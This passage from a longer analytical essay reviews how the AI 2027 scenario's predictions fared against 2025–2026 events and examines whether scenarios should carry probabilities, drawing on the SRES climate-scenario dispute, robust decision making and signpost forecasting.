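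Something like this happened with the OECD's numbers. The four rules imply horizons of about 5, 7, 8 and 9 hours for November 2026, but METR measured up to 27. A simpler explanation than accelerating progress is that all four rules started from a doubling time of seven months, which was already out of date. Metavert reports that METR's fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days, just over four months. Steady doubling at that rate would have produced about 19 hours by November. A planner who compared only the four rules would conclude that progress is accelerating, because the nine-hour figure is closest to METR's measurement.

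One remedy is to add "something else" to the list. Suppose it gets a prior of 5%, and an observation arrives that has a likelihood of 0.02 under all the named scenarios and perhaps 0.20 under "something else". The posterior for "something else" is

(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.34

The figure of 0.20 is close to a guess, since nobody can say how likely an event is in a future they have not described. The result is therefore more useful as a warning than as an estimate. A workable rule is to reconsider the whole set of scenarios whenever an observation had a likelihood below, say, 5% under every one of them.

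The four governance paths cannot miss an outcome in this way, because path C includes everything that the other three leave out, but this also means that path C can hide a surprise. If insurers refused to cover any developer without an approved safety audit, they could end up controlling the release of frontier models while Congress and the states did nothing. The judges would correctly record path C, but the company had planned for a future with no specialised regulator and would now face one that voters had not chosen and attorneys general could not overrule. The planners need to write that story as soon as the first large insurer asks for an audit, even though the outcome would still be labelled path C.

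## AI 2027 checked against events

*AI 2027*, a predictive scenario from April 2025, is the best-documented case of an AI scenario being tracked after publication. It contains many dated, numerical predictions. Its authors have graded these predictions twice and published each change in their forecasts. Outsiders have also checked the scenario and sometimes reached different verdicts on the same events.

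### How the authors measure pace

The authors' method has four steps: write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly on track or going somewhere else entirely, and adjust expectations to be faster or slower. To measure speed, they give each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means that progress matches the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. They combine these values into one multiplier, m, and use it to stretch or shrink the timeline:

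new date = start + (date in the scenario − start) / m

The scenario starts in April 2025, and AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, which are 21 and 32 months after the start. If events move at 0.65 times the scenario's pace (m = 0.65), these become 32 and 49 months, so the same developments would run from December 2027 to May 2029. The authors also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly from now on, and allowing for that moved their estimate to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

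### The results

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Both are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The project got 65% by averaging by category, because it is less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what they will achieve with it. That is a good reason, but the choice of average changes the result by up to 19 points, so it would be better to fix the weights before the results come in.

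The individual results varied widely:

- **Software tasks.** The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%. The starting score was 72%, so models made only about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- **Money.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, four months late.
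- **Time horizon.** METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' April 2025 model. But the graph they published at the time contained an error, and compared with that curve the pace was 0.66.
- **Research speed-up.** The authors had estimated how much AI was accelerating AI software research, and they now think their figure for early 2025 was too high. By the end of 2025 the speed-up had only reached about the level they had originally assumed for the scenario's start.

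A multiplier is a poor measure of the last item because AI 2027 was more wrong about the starting point than about the rate of growth.

The AI Futures Project judged most of the non-numerical predictions in AI 2027 to be on pace, but some were easy to get right. The project admits that the description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true at publication. AI 2027 was wrong on a harder prediction, which put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The project estimated the real lead among American companies at zero to two months.

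By August 2026 the estimate had risen from 65%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's and used 75% as their working figure. However, they had also removed the old benchmark predictions, including the missed SWE-bench prediction, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. The rise therefore reflects a different list of predictions as well as faster progress.

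Their largest error was on public salience, meaning how many Americans would treat AI as an important issue. They suspected that their survey measure was flawed, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader replied that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it, and trusted the survey more. One author relayed another objection, that public awareness does not make AI improve faster and so should count when grading the scenario but not when estimating the speed of AI progress. Leaving it out would have produced earlier dates.

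Most other forecasters made the opposite mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, and that people with the best records of forecasting world events had underestimated it even more. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic.

### Early predictions that other views shared

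The scenario's near accuracy about 2025 does little to support its account of 2027. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review published that October, said that even a hardcore sceptic would probably not have expected the scenario to be much further off for 2025. Another said their own technical expectations diverged from the scenario only at the start of 2027. If both are right, the early results were about as likely under slower scenarios, so they provide little evidence for one scenario over another. The AI Futures Project likewise expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say with confidence whether the take-off would begin in 2027.

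The figures for 2026 are a more demanding test. Revenue is well ahead of the scenario, in which the leading company's annualised revenue reaches $55 billion that year. Anthropic's had reached $81 billion by the end of October. The time horizon is far behind. A central version of the authors' old model implied an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year, but METR's latest value for publicly available models was up to 27 hours, even at the easier 50% success rate.

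### Which OSWorld?

*Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that events were behind the scenario by "weeks, not months". Kokotajlo and his co-authors had predicted a score of 65% for mid-2025 on OSWorld, a test of computer use, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in late September. But a reader, Aaron Staley, pointed out that the 62% came from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version. He estimated that the best score on the original test might be about 56%, which would be a clear miss.

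The reviewer corrected the post but maintained that the two versions were interchangeable. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 28% on the old version and 36% on the new one, while OpenAI's Operator had dropped from 38% to 31%. A skilled person scored about 70% on both. Staley then withdrew the claim that growth was obviously slower than predicted. The reviewer's argument is good enough for a rough impression, but the disputed miss was only three points and changing the version had moved scores by seven or eight, so the evidence could not show whether the prediction had come close.

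SWE-bench Verified caused a similar problem. The review put Sonnet 4.5 at 82% and Opus 4.1 at about 80% because it counted results in which a model makes several parallel attempts and a scoring system picks the best. The AI Futures Project used 74.5% for Opus 4.1. The forecast's wording, "mid-2025 agents will score 85%", allows either way of counting.

### A tracker with no label for "wrong"

An independent tracker follows 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. Its maintainer has no connection to the authors and uses AI agents to collect evidence, but approves every change of status personally. The counts in April 2026 were:

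| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three add up to 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%. Another 22 have no verdict yet, and 27 of the 31 verdicts so far are favourable.

None of the six labels means that a prediction has failed. Only "behind" can count against the scenario, and it still suggests that the event is coming. The maintainer lists evidence on both sides for each prediction and states what would change its status, which is more than most scorecards offer. But a prediction whose date has passed needs a label such as "did not happen by the deadline". *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades Aschenbrenner's essay, includes the label "wrong" as well as "open" and "pending".

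"Ahead" is also a problem for the scenario, even though an early arrival looks like a forecasting success. The maintainer noticed that the scenario's security risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. In spring 2026, for instance, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own, about a year before the maintainer expected this from the scenario. If AI can hack at an expert level a year early, while humans still do most AI research, events are happening in a different order from the scenario, and governments have to deal with the danger under different conditions.

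### How the governance predictions fared

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) looked mainly at politics. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed to the scenario's original timelines and had been the most cautious of the forecasters. A year later it found "an unnerving number of parallels" with the scenario, though it acknowledged that it could not measure how many details were right. Some of the parallels are weaker than they look:

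| In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon gives the leading AI company more contracts | Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, but in February 2026 the defence secretary declared it a supply-chain risk |
| People who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or influence inside the company | The president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and a judge blocked the supply-chain designation |
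| The government threatens to use the Defense Production Act to concentrate AI resources | The Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic remove safety restrictions |
| The company keeps a dangerous model secret | Anthropic published its findings about Mythos Preview and gave about 40 organisations access |

AI 2027 was broadly right that the government would become more involved and that AI safety would become a political issue. But in the scenario the government and the leading company begin as partners, while the actual government tried to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. FutureSearch notes that OpenAI, which accepted those terms, fits the scenario better. A company preparing for the scenario would have needed staff with security clearances, but Anthropic needed a lawyer who could challenge the government in court.

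The clearest failure concerns China. The scenario's mid-2026 section, titled "China Wakes Up", describes the Chinese government combining the country's AI projects and prioritizing the acquisition of computing power. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that this did not seem to have happened. It also judged that OpenAI and Anthropic did not deserve the security rating the scenario gives its leading company, because neither was secure against current AI agents.

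The same update also called the prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind "basically right". An early copy based this on a gap of about four months, which the project later corrected to about seven months while keeping the verdict. Six months is reasonably close to both, but without a stated margin the reader cannot tell what gap would have made the prediction wrong.

FutureSearch moved its own forecast for a "superhuman coder" from 2032 to 2031. The term means an AI that is faster, cheaper and at least as good as a company's best engineer. The one-year change seems a proportionate response to such loose parallels.

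### Forecasts that moved in both directions

The AI 2027 forecasts moved later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. Their main milestone was an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder (median) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
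| April 2026 | Automated coder (median) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder (median) | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave several reasons for the April change. METR had revised its tests, new models had continued the fast trend, and the forecasters had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. The first three reasons concern the speed of progress. The last lowers the level of ability required, which may be correct but depends more on personal judgement.

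For August, the authors added a method based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assumed that the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 something like a lower bound, and starting from that value the same formula gives spring 2030.

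This method, a revenue-based one and the older one based on time horizons all produced similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the authors chose the parameters for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. They said they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but conceded that they might have been subconsciously biased and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results beforehand.

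They also changed what they were forecasting. Since August, their dates have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, which they had previously left unclear. This assumption makes technical forecasts easier to compare but harder to disprove. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for companies to slow down. If companies slow down and superhuman AI researchers fail to arrive in 2027, people will disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or its condition unmet. The forecasters could prevent that by stating how large a slowdown would cancel the forecast.

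### METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration

The November revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central measurement as a 1.9-fold increase in speed. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

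The estimate varies more with the choice of analysis than that interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. METR also warned that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

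Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from these figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives 1.72.) That put this one measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*, less than three months after the authors had put overall progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace. They now expected the arrival in 2027 of a *superhuman AI researcher*, an AI system that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

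Even Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Such a surprising observation may mean the model is wrong, but they looked for faults in it and reached no firm conclusion. The observation may also be wrong. If METR's figure of 1.4 for all companies is closer to the truth, the same arithmetic gives a speed-up of only about 1.3.

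The estimate also matters for a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is met when AI progress runs twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Because the estimate is 1.9 and its interval includes 2, it remains uncertain whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

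### Does faster AI research mean superintelligence soon?

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later objected to what people inferred from them. Tadepalli's main point is that METR studied the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often accept that AI will automate AI research. They doubt that superintelligence will soon follow, because AI systems might still lack the data to master other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence about whether it will.

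An example with invented probabilities shows how far the objection goes. Suppose there are three possibilities for the end of 2027:

| Possibility | Prior | Likelihood of METR's result | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research, and superintelligence follows quickly | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| AI automates AI research, but progress elsewhere is slow | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| AI does not automate AI research by then | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

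Tadepalli is right that METR's result does not help distinguish the first two possibilities. It is equally likely under both, so their ratio stays at two to three. But the probability of early superintelligence rises from 20% to 34%, because the third possibility becomes much less likely. Anyone who doubted that AI would automate AI research should therefore raise their estimate of early superintelligence, while someone who already expected this automation should hardly change theirs. Distinguishing the first two possibilities would require evidence from fields where data are scarce and answers are hard to check.

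Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute researchers use for experiments. In one model, if experiment compute had grown to twice its trend level, that alone could have sped up progress by a factor of 1.24. Some growth above trend is likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute.

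The employees' own estimates are hard to believe as well. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to use current models instead of older ones. On the same assumptions, that implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The two companies' staff answered different questions, but asking what people would give up is probably the better method because it makes exaggeration easier to notice.

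In the commentary *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the earlier forecasts and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and against any plan that works only if the decisive events happen that year or only if they don't.

### Speed along one path

The multiplier measures how fast events are moving along the scenario's path and assumes that they are still on it. If an event was due p months after the start and has not happened after T months, its multiplier is at most p/T. That limit shrinks over time but never reaches zero, so an event that will never happen looks the same as one that is late.

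"China Wakes Up" was due about 15 months after the scenario's start. The authors noted in August 2026, after 16 months, that it had not happened. Under the formula, its pace would have been no more than 0.94, which is a trivial delay. At 75% of the scenario's speed, it should happen around December 2026. If it doesn't, the authors could stretch the timeline again, or they could adopt a rule, such as counting a prediction as a miss once twice the expected time has passed, which here would be October 2027.

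A wide spread of multipliers is also a sign that events have departed from the scenario. When revenue is ahead of the scenario, the time horizon is far behind it and the Chinese government has not done what the story required, an average of 75% describes none of them. The third step is to check whether events are going in a different direction, but it has no criteria for deciding. The developments on which the rest of the story depends could be listed in advance, such as the size of the leading company's lead. With a nine-month lead, that company can stop to test a dangerous model without losing its place, which it could not do with a lead of two weeks.

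A multiplier helps the company in the worked example estimate when more capable models will arrive, and so how soon its safety tests and records must be ready. Like RAND's indicators, it cannot show who will regulate those models.

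## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

The company's planners gave their four paths probabilities of 30%, 45%, 15% and 10%. Most people who publish AI scenarios decline to assign them. The Government Office for Science puts the likelihood of its five futures "outside the scope of this report". Hobbs and colleagues, writing for the OECD, say that "probabilities are not assigned to the different scenarios" because the future of AI is so uncertain. *Preparing for the Age of AI*, by the German institute appliedAI, is a rare exception. It covers the next three years and gives a plateau a 5% probability, continued progress at the recent pace 50%, and acceleration 45%.

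Scenario planners who refuse to assign probabilities still make some judgement of likelihood. Hobbs and colleagues call all four of their scenarios plausible, and nobody would spend months on a scenario they thought had one chance in a million. The disagreement is about how much more specific that judgement should be.

### The dispute over the SRES scenarios

Climate researchers argued in 2001 about whether scenarios should carry probabilities. The year before, the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES) had presented 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions, which modellers had produced with six computer models. Annual emissions in 2100 ranged from about 5 billion tonnes of carbon in one prominent scenario to 30 billion in another. The report highlighted a few "marker" scenarios but described them as "no more or less likely than any other scenarios".

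That May, the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001), arguing that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) later summarised the case for probabilities: if experts don't supply them, decision-makers will make up their own, without the techniques that help experts control their biases.

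Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had led the SRES team, and his colleague Grubler answered in July in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001). They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur".

Two weeks later, Wigley and Raper (2001) did what Schneider had feared. They wanted to estimate the probability of different amounts of warming and needed weights for the emissions scenarios. SRES offered none, so they assumed that 35 of the scenarios were equally likely and arrived at a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C for this century. The range therefore depended partly on how many high and low scenarios the SRES team happened to write, although the team had never meant the count to be informative.

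The SRES developers stood by their decision not to assign probabilities. They called the marker scenarios "equally sound" and said this did not mean "equally likely", but they didn't explain what it did mean. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, a 2007 review for the US Climate Change Science Program, many later users still assigned probabilities, either by counting scenarios or by spreading probability evenly over the whole range.

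The review took a middle position, finding the case for probabilities strongest when a scenario's main output is one number, such as emissions, and weakest when the scenario is a complex story. SRES had started as a set of stories, but most people used only its emissions figures, so the review suggested that its developers should perhaps have said more about likelihood. The IPCC has since compromised by giving a likely range of warming for each emissions scenario but no probability that the scenario itself will happen. This sensibly separates uncertainty about physics from uncertainty about politics, but it left readers to guess how likely RCP8.5 was.

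By the same standard, the OECD has a weaker case than the British government for refusing to assign probabilities. Because the four OECD scenarios differ mainly in pace, Hobbs and colleagues could have estimated the probability that the time horizon in mid-2030 will be below four hours, between four hours and two days, and so on. The British scenarios are much harder to assign probabilities to because they combine six uncertainties with a good deal of narrative.

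### Objections to probabilities, and replies

Critics say that probabilities have no basis under deep uncertainty because there is no record to estimate them from, such as how often countries have chosen to regulate frontier AI. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, add that officials tend to believe whichever experts' probabilities suit their own values, and then treat the numbers as facts.

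The usual reply is that forecasters who know little should give a wider range rather than none at all. Demographers and economists publish probabilities for population and growth, although people's choices determine both. *Global-Change Scenarios* accepts this reply but concedes that the range may become too wide to be useful. I think the critics are right that we can't give precise probabilities for the four paths, but wrong that we know too little to give any. It would be hard to justify giving path B 45% rather than 40%, but few people would call a verified agreement with China by the end of 2028 more likely than state enforcement. Planners who dislike numbers can at least say "more likely" or "roughly equal".

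Scenarios that carry probabilities should also show how much experts disagree, because a median alone hides this. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' AI forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and the other half from differences between people.

Probabilities may also lead readers to prepare only for the most likely scenario, but readers single out scenarios even when none has a probability. Given a high, a middle and a low scenario, many people take the middle one as the forecast, which is why some developers insist on an even number of scenarios. Most later studies used only two or three of the 40 SRES scenarios. A low probability doesn't have to lead to neglect either. Safety regulators and defence planners routinely prepare for dangers they consider far less than 1% likely, and appliedAI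 gives its plateau scenario a probability of only 5% but still treats the measures it would require as the minimum that Europe should do.

Leaving out a probability can also cause trouble. In 2002 a Pentagon office asked the consulting firm Global Business Network for a worst case of abrupt climate change. The consultants imagined Europe cooling rapidly and 400 million people migrating between 2010 and 2020, but did not say how likely this was. In early 2004 a London newspaper claimed to have obtained the study secretly and used it to attack American climate policy, and other papers suggested the government had suppressed it. The Pentagon replied, correctly, that the study was speculative and written by consultants. Officials would have had a better answer if the study had stated a probability, though the story might still have run.

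A more technical objection is that a scenario describes one point in a continuum, and the probability of any single point is practically zero. This is true of a story with exact dates and figures, but most scenarios are meant to represent a range of similar futures, which can have a probability well above zero. "High growth" covers many growth rates, and path A covers every route to a federal blocking power. The difficulty is saying where each range ends. The planners have done this for the four paths, but nobody could say exactly where Augmented Growth becomes Transformation Economy.

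Some planners prefer to leave the probabilities to decision-makers. That works when a few managers help write the scenarios and can argue about every assumption. It works less well for scenarios intended for every British government department, because most of the officials who use them will know less about AI than the people who wrote them. If the scenarios included probabilities, officials would still be free to ignore them.

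Publishing probabilities may also influence events. If a government announced that a law was 80% likely, companies might lobby harder against it and make it less likely. A vivid scenario could have the same effect even without a number.

### Hidden weights and scores

The case for giving scenarios probabilities starts with the need to divide a limited budget among them. Suppose a company can afford 20 lawyers to prepare for four scenarios. Assigning five to each is still a judgement, because it makes sense only if the scenarios deserve equal weight. A scenario's weight depends on both how likely it is and how much the lawyers would achieve in it. Unless the planners write these down separately, a colleague who disagrees with the allocation can't tell which one to dispute.

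Stated probabilities can also be scored. The *Brier score* adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome, counting the path that happened as 1 and the others as 0:

(p_A − o_A)² + (p_B − o_B)² + (p_C − o_C)² + (p_D − o_D)²

Lower scores are better. If the country ends up on path B, the company's forecast scores 0.09 + 0.3025 + 0.0225 + 0.01, or about 0.43, compared with 0.75 for someone who gave each path 25%. If it ends up on path D, the company's forecast scores about 1.13, which is worse than equal weights.

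The median expert in the panel that Murphy and colleagues describe gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. According to Live Science, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. This one result does not show that 60% was wrong, because unlikely things happen, but a series of similarly early results would show that the panel expects progress too late. Nobody can build up such a record from scenarios without probabilities.

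### When probabilities can add up to 100%

The scenarios' probabilities add up to 100% only if the scenarios are *exclusive*, so that no two can both occur, and *exhaustive*, so that no other outcome is possible. The four governance paths meet both conditions by design.

The British scenarios overlap, and the Government Office for Science doesn't claim that they cover every possibility. If an official gave Open Frontier 40% and Slow Burn 40%, a world with slow progress and moderate disruption might count towards both or neither. The office is therefore right not to attach probabilities to the scenarios as they stand.

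Forecasters can make overlapping scenarios mutually exclusive by asking which one will match reality *best*. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for three scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, a reader objected that the institute had reported the results as the probability of each scenario, rather than the probability that each would be the best match. The institute agreed to correct this. A world could match the rapid scenario better than the other two and still lack much of what that scenario describes.

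The same reader suspected a more serious fault. The survey asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030. A forecaster who is certain that 60% will choose "moderate" and 40% "rapid" should answer 60 and 40, despite having no doubt about which scenario will win. The reader was not sure that this was an error, but people could easily mistake these vote shares for the probability of each scenario winning.

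The three appliedAI projections are closer to a proper set. They differ only in speed, and their probabilities add up to 100%. But in the plateau projection AI improves "only marginally", and in the middle one it improves at "roughly" the recent pace. Two judges could disagree about which had occurred, so the institute would need to set criteria for deciding this before anyone could score the forecast.

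### Choosing without probabilities

Lempert and colleagues offered a way around the SRES dispute. Nakicenovic was one of them, so their proposal was partly a constructive follow-up to the refusal of 2001. In the ordinary method, which they call *predict-then-act*, experts agree on probabilities and analysts then find the policy with the best expected result. In their alternative, *robust decision making*, analysts start with a policy, test it in a very large number of possible futures, and look for those in which it does badly. They then try to add a cheap hedge against those failures, and repeat until they have a policy that performs acceptably in almost all the futures.

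Predict-then-act and robust decision making can use the same computer runs. An analyst following predict-then-act would take thousands of runs and report how probable each amount of warming is, while one following robust decision making would use scenario discovery to find which assumptions make a policy fail.

For example, suppose the company is choosing between three policies: building a team in Washington, building teams in several state capitals, or first improving its records of training runs and safety tests and hiring lawyers later at a higher price. The table gives the cost of each policy in millions of dollars, followed in brackets by its *regret*, the extra cost compared with the best policy for that path. All the numbers are invented.

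| Policy | Path A | Path B | Path C | Path D | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington team | 10 (0) | 40 (30) | 20 (12) | 30 (10) | 30 |
| State teams | 40 (30) | 10 (0) | 25 (17) | 45 (25) | 30 |
| Records first | 22 (12) | 22 (12) | 8 (0) | 20 (0) | 12 |

No policy is best on every path. A planner who wants to avoid the worst mistakes would choose "records first", because its largest regret, 12, is smaller than that of any other policy. The planner can apply this rule, called *minimax regret*, without assigning probabilities to the paths.

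The rule needs a list of futures, and the choice of futures can decide the result. Suppose someone adds an unlikely version of path C in which hackers steal the records, and "records first" costs $60 million more than the best alternative. The largest regret for that policy is now $60 million, so the rule rejects it, even if the chance of the theft is one in a million. The obvious response is to leave out the theft because it is too unlikely, but that is a judgement of probability.

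The rule also ignores what the company knows. A manager who was nearly certain of path B would be foolish to spend $22 million when $10 million would do. With the company's own probabilities, the expected regrets are $16.3 million for the Washington team, $14.1 million for the state teams and $9 million for "records first". The more useful question is how likely path B would have to be before the state teams became the better choice. If the other three paths keep their relative sizes, the answer is

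P(B) > 19/31 ≈ 61%

Managers who put the probability of path B at 40% would therefore choose the same policy as those who put it at 55%, so they don't need to settle the disagreement. If neither chamber of Congress votes for a blocking power by the end of 2027, the probability of path B would rise to 57%. "Records first" would still have the lower expected regret, at $8.6 million against $9.9 million.

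Lempert and colleagues show how likely severe damage and a highly variable climate would have to be to justify abandoning one climate strategy. Experts then need to agree only on whether a few probabilities lie above or below a threshold, rather than on a full set of probabilities.

Lempert and colleagues admit that the method involves its own subjective choices about which models to run, which futures to include and which policies to consider. They also accept that predict-then-act is probably more useful when people understand a problem well or have few ways to hedge. The company has a fairly cheap hedge, which makes robust decision making attractive. If "records first" cost $40 million on every path, the managers would have to go back to arguing about path B.

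### Twenty policy options for Europe

*AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), applies a simpler version of this idea to European AI policy. It starts from CFG's five core scenarios: Plateau, Big AI (a few firms dominate), Arms Race, Diplomacy and Takeoff. The team collected more than 40 candidate policies, mostly from its own earlier work. Seven staff members then independently scored each policy from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and judged how it would perform in each scenario. They also stated their overall confidence in each policy and voted for their ten favourites.

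CFG kept 20 policies that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and votes. It flagged a policy as potentially controversial if at least three of the seven evaluators thought it had serious disadvantages in particular scenarios or that its value depended heavily on which scenario occurred.

The published list briefly explains how each policy would fare. For example, a partnership with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India would be essential in Arms Race, where a superpower could isolate these countries one by one. It would be only moderately useful in Takeoff, because AI would advance faster than diplomats could negotiate. These explanations are more helpful than the label "robust" alone, because a reader who considers Takeoff likely can rate the policy lower.

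The test shows less about which policies to choose first. CFG did not compare each policy with the best alternative use of the same money, so it measured something closer to "useful in every scenario" than to low regret. Almost any sensible investment is useful in every scenario if its cost is ignored. CFG also warns governments against picking and choosing from the list, but a government that can't afford all 20 policies must choose. CFG's summary and conclusion each seem to name six very urgent policies, but only four appear in both.

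Probabilities would have shown how much weight each scenario received, though they would not have solved every problem. Without them, an evaluator who privately expected an arms race could favour policies suited to one through the confidence score and the top-ten vote. CFG describes the scores as indicative and based on expert judgement. All seven evaluators worked for the organisation that wrote the scenarios, so it would be worth repeating the evaluation with outsiders to check the results.

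appliedAI also sorts its proposals by robustness, with 19 "no-regret" measures and 12 that depend on progress continuing or accelerating. By its own estimates, one of those two things is 95% likely. Any of the 12 that would help in both cases is therefore nearly as safe a choice as the 19, which is easy to see only because the institute published its probabilities.

### Putting the probabilities on the signposts

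Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, observe that "robustness comes at a cost", and that the more probable one scenario becomes, the more a policy should aim at it. But they think people forecast poorly when the event is years away and hard to define. Their solution is to forecast the signposts instead of the scenarios.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied forecasting since the 1980s, co-wrote *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020), which proposes combining scenarios with forecasts. It argues that scenarios give too broad a view of the future to act on, and forecasts give too narrow a view. It therefore recommends that scenario planners describe the possible futures and that forecasters estimate the probability of early events that would point to one or another. The paper calls a group of questions about such events a *question cluster*. Each question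 has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant.

Scoblic and Tetlock's example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, ranging from "Triumphant" to "Imploding". For the "Triumphant" scenario, they suggest asking whether China would control the disputed island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television would overtake Voice of America among African viewers. The questions cover different subjects so that one misleading answer does not determine the conclusion.

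The main advantage over an ordinary list of signposts is that a forecast can change before anything happens. The company expects, with a probability of 37%, that a chamber of Congress will pass a bill with blocking power by the end of 2027. Path A would then be 57% likely, and otherwise 14%. If good forecasters raised the chance of a vote to 60%, the company could update at once:

P(A) = 0.60 × 0.57 + 0.40 × 0.14 ≈ 0.40

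The probability of Path A would rise from 30% to 40% months before the vote, and the company could use that time to look for lawyers in Washington.

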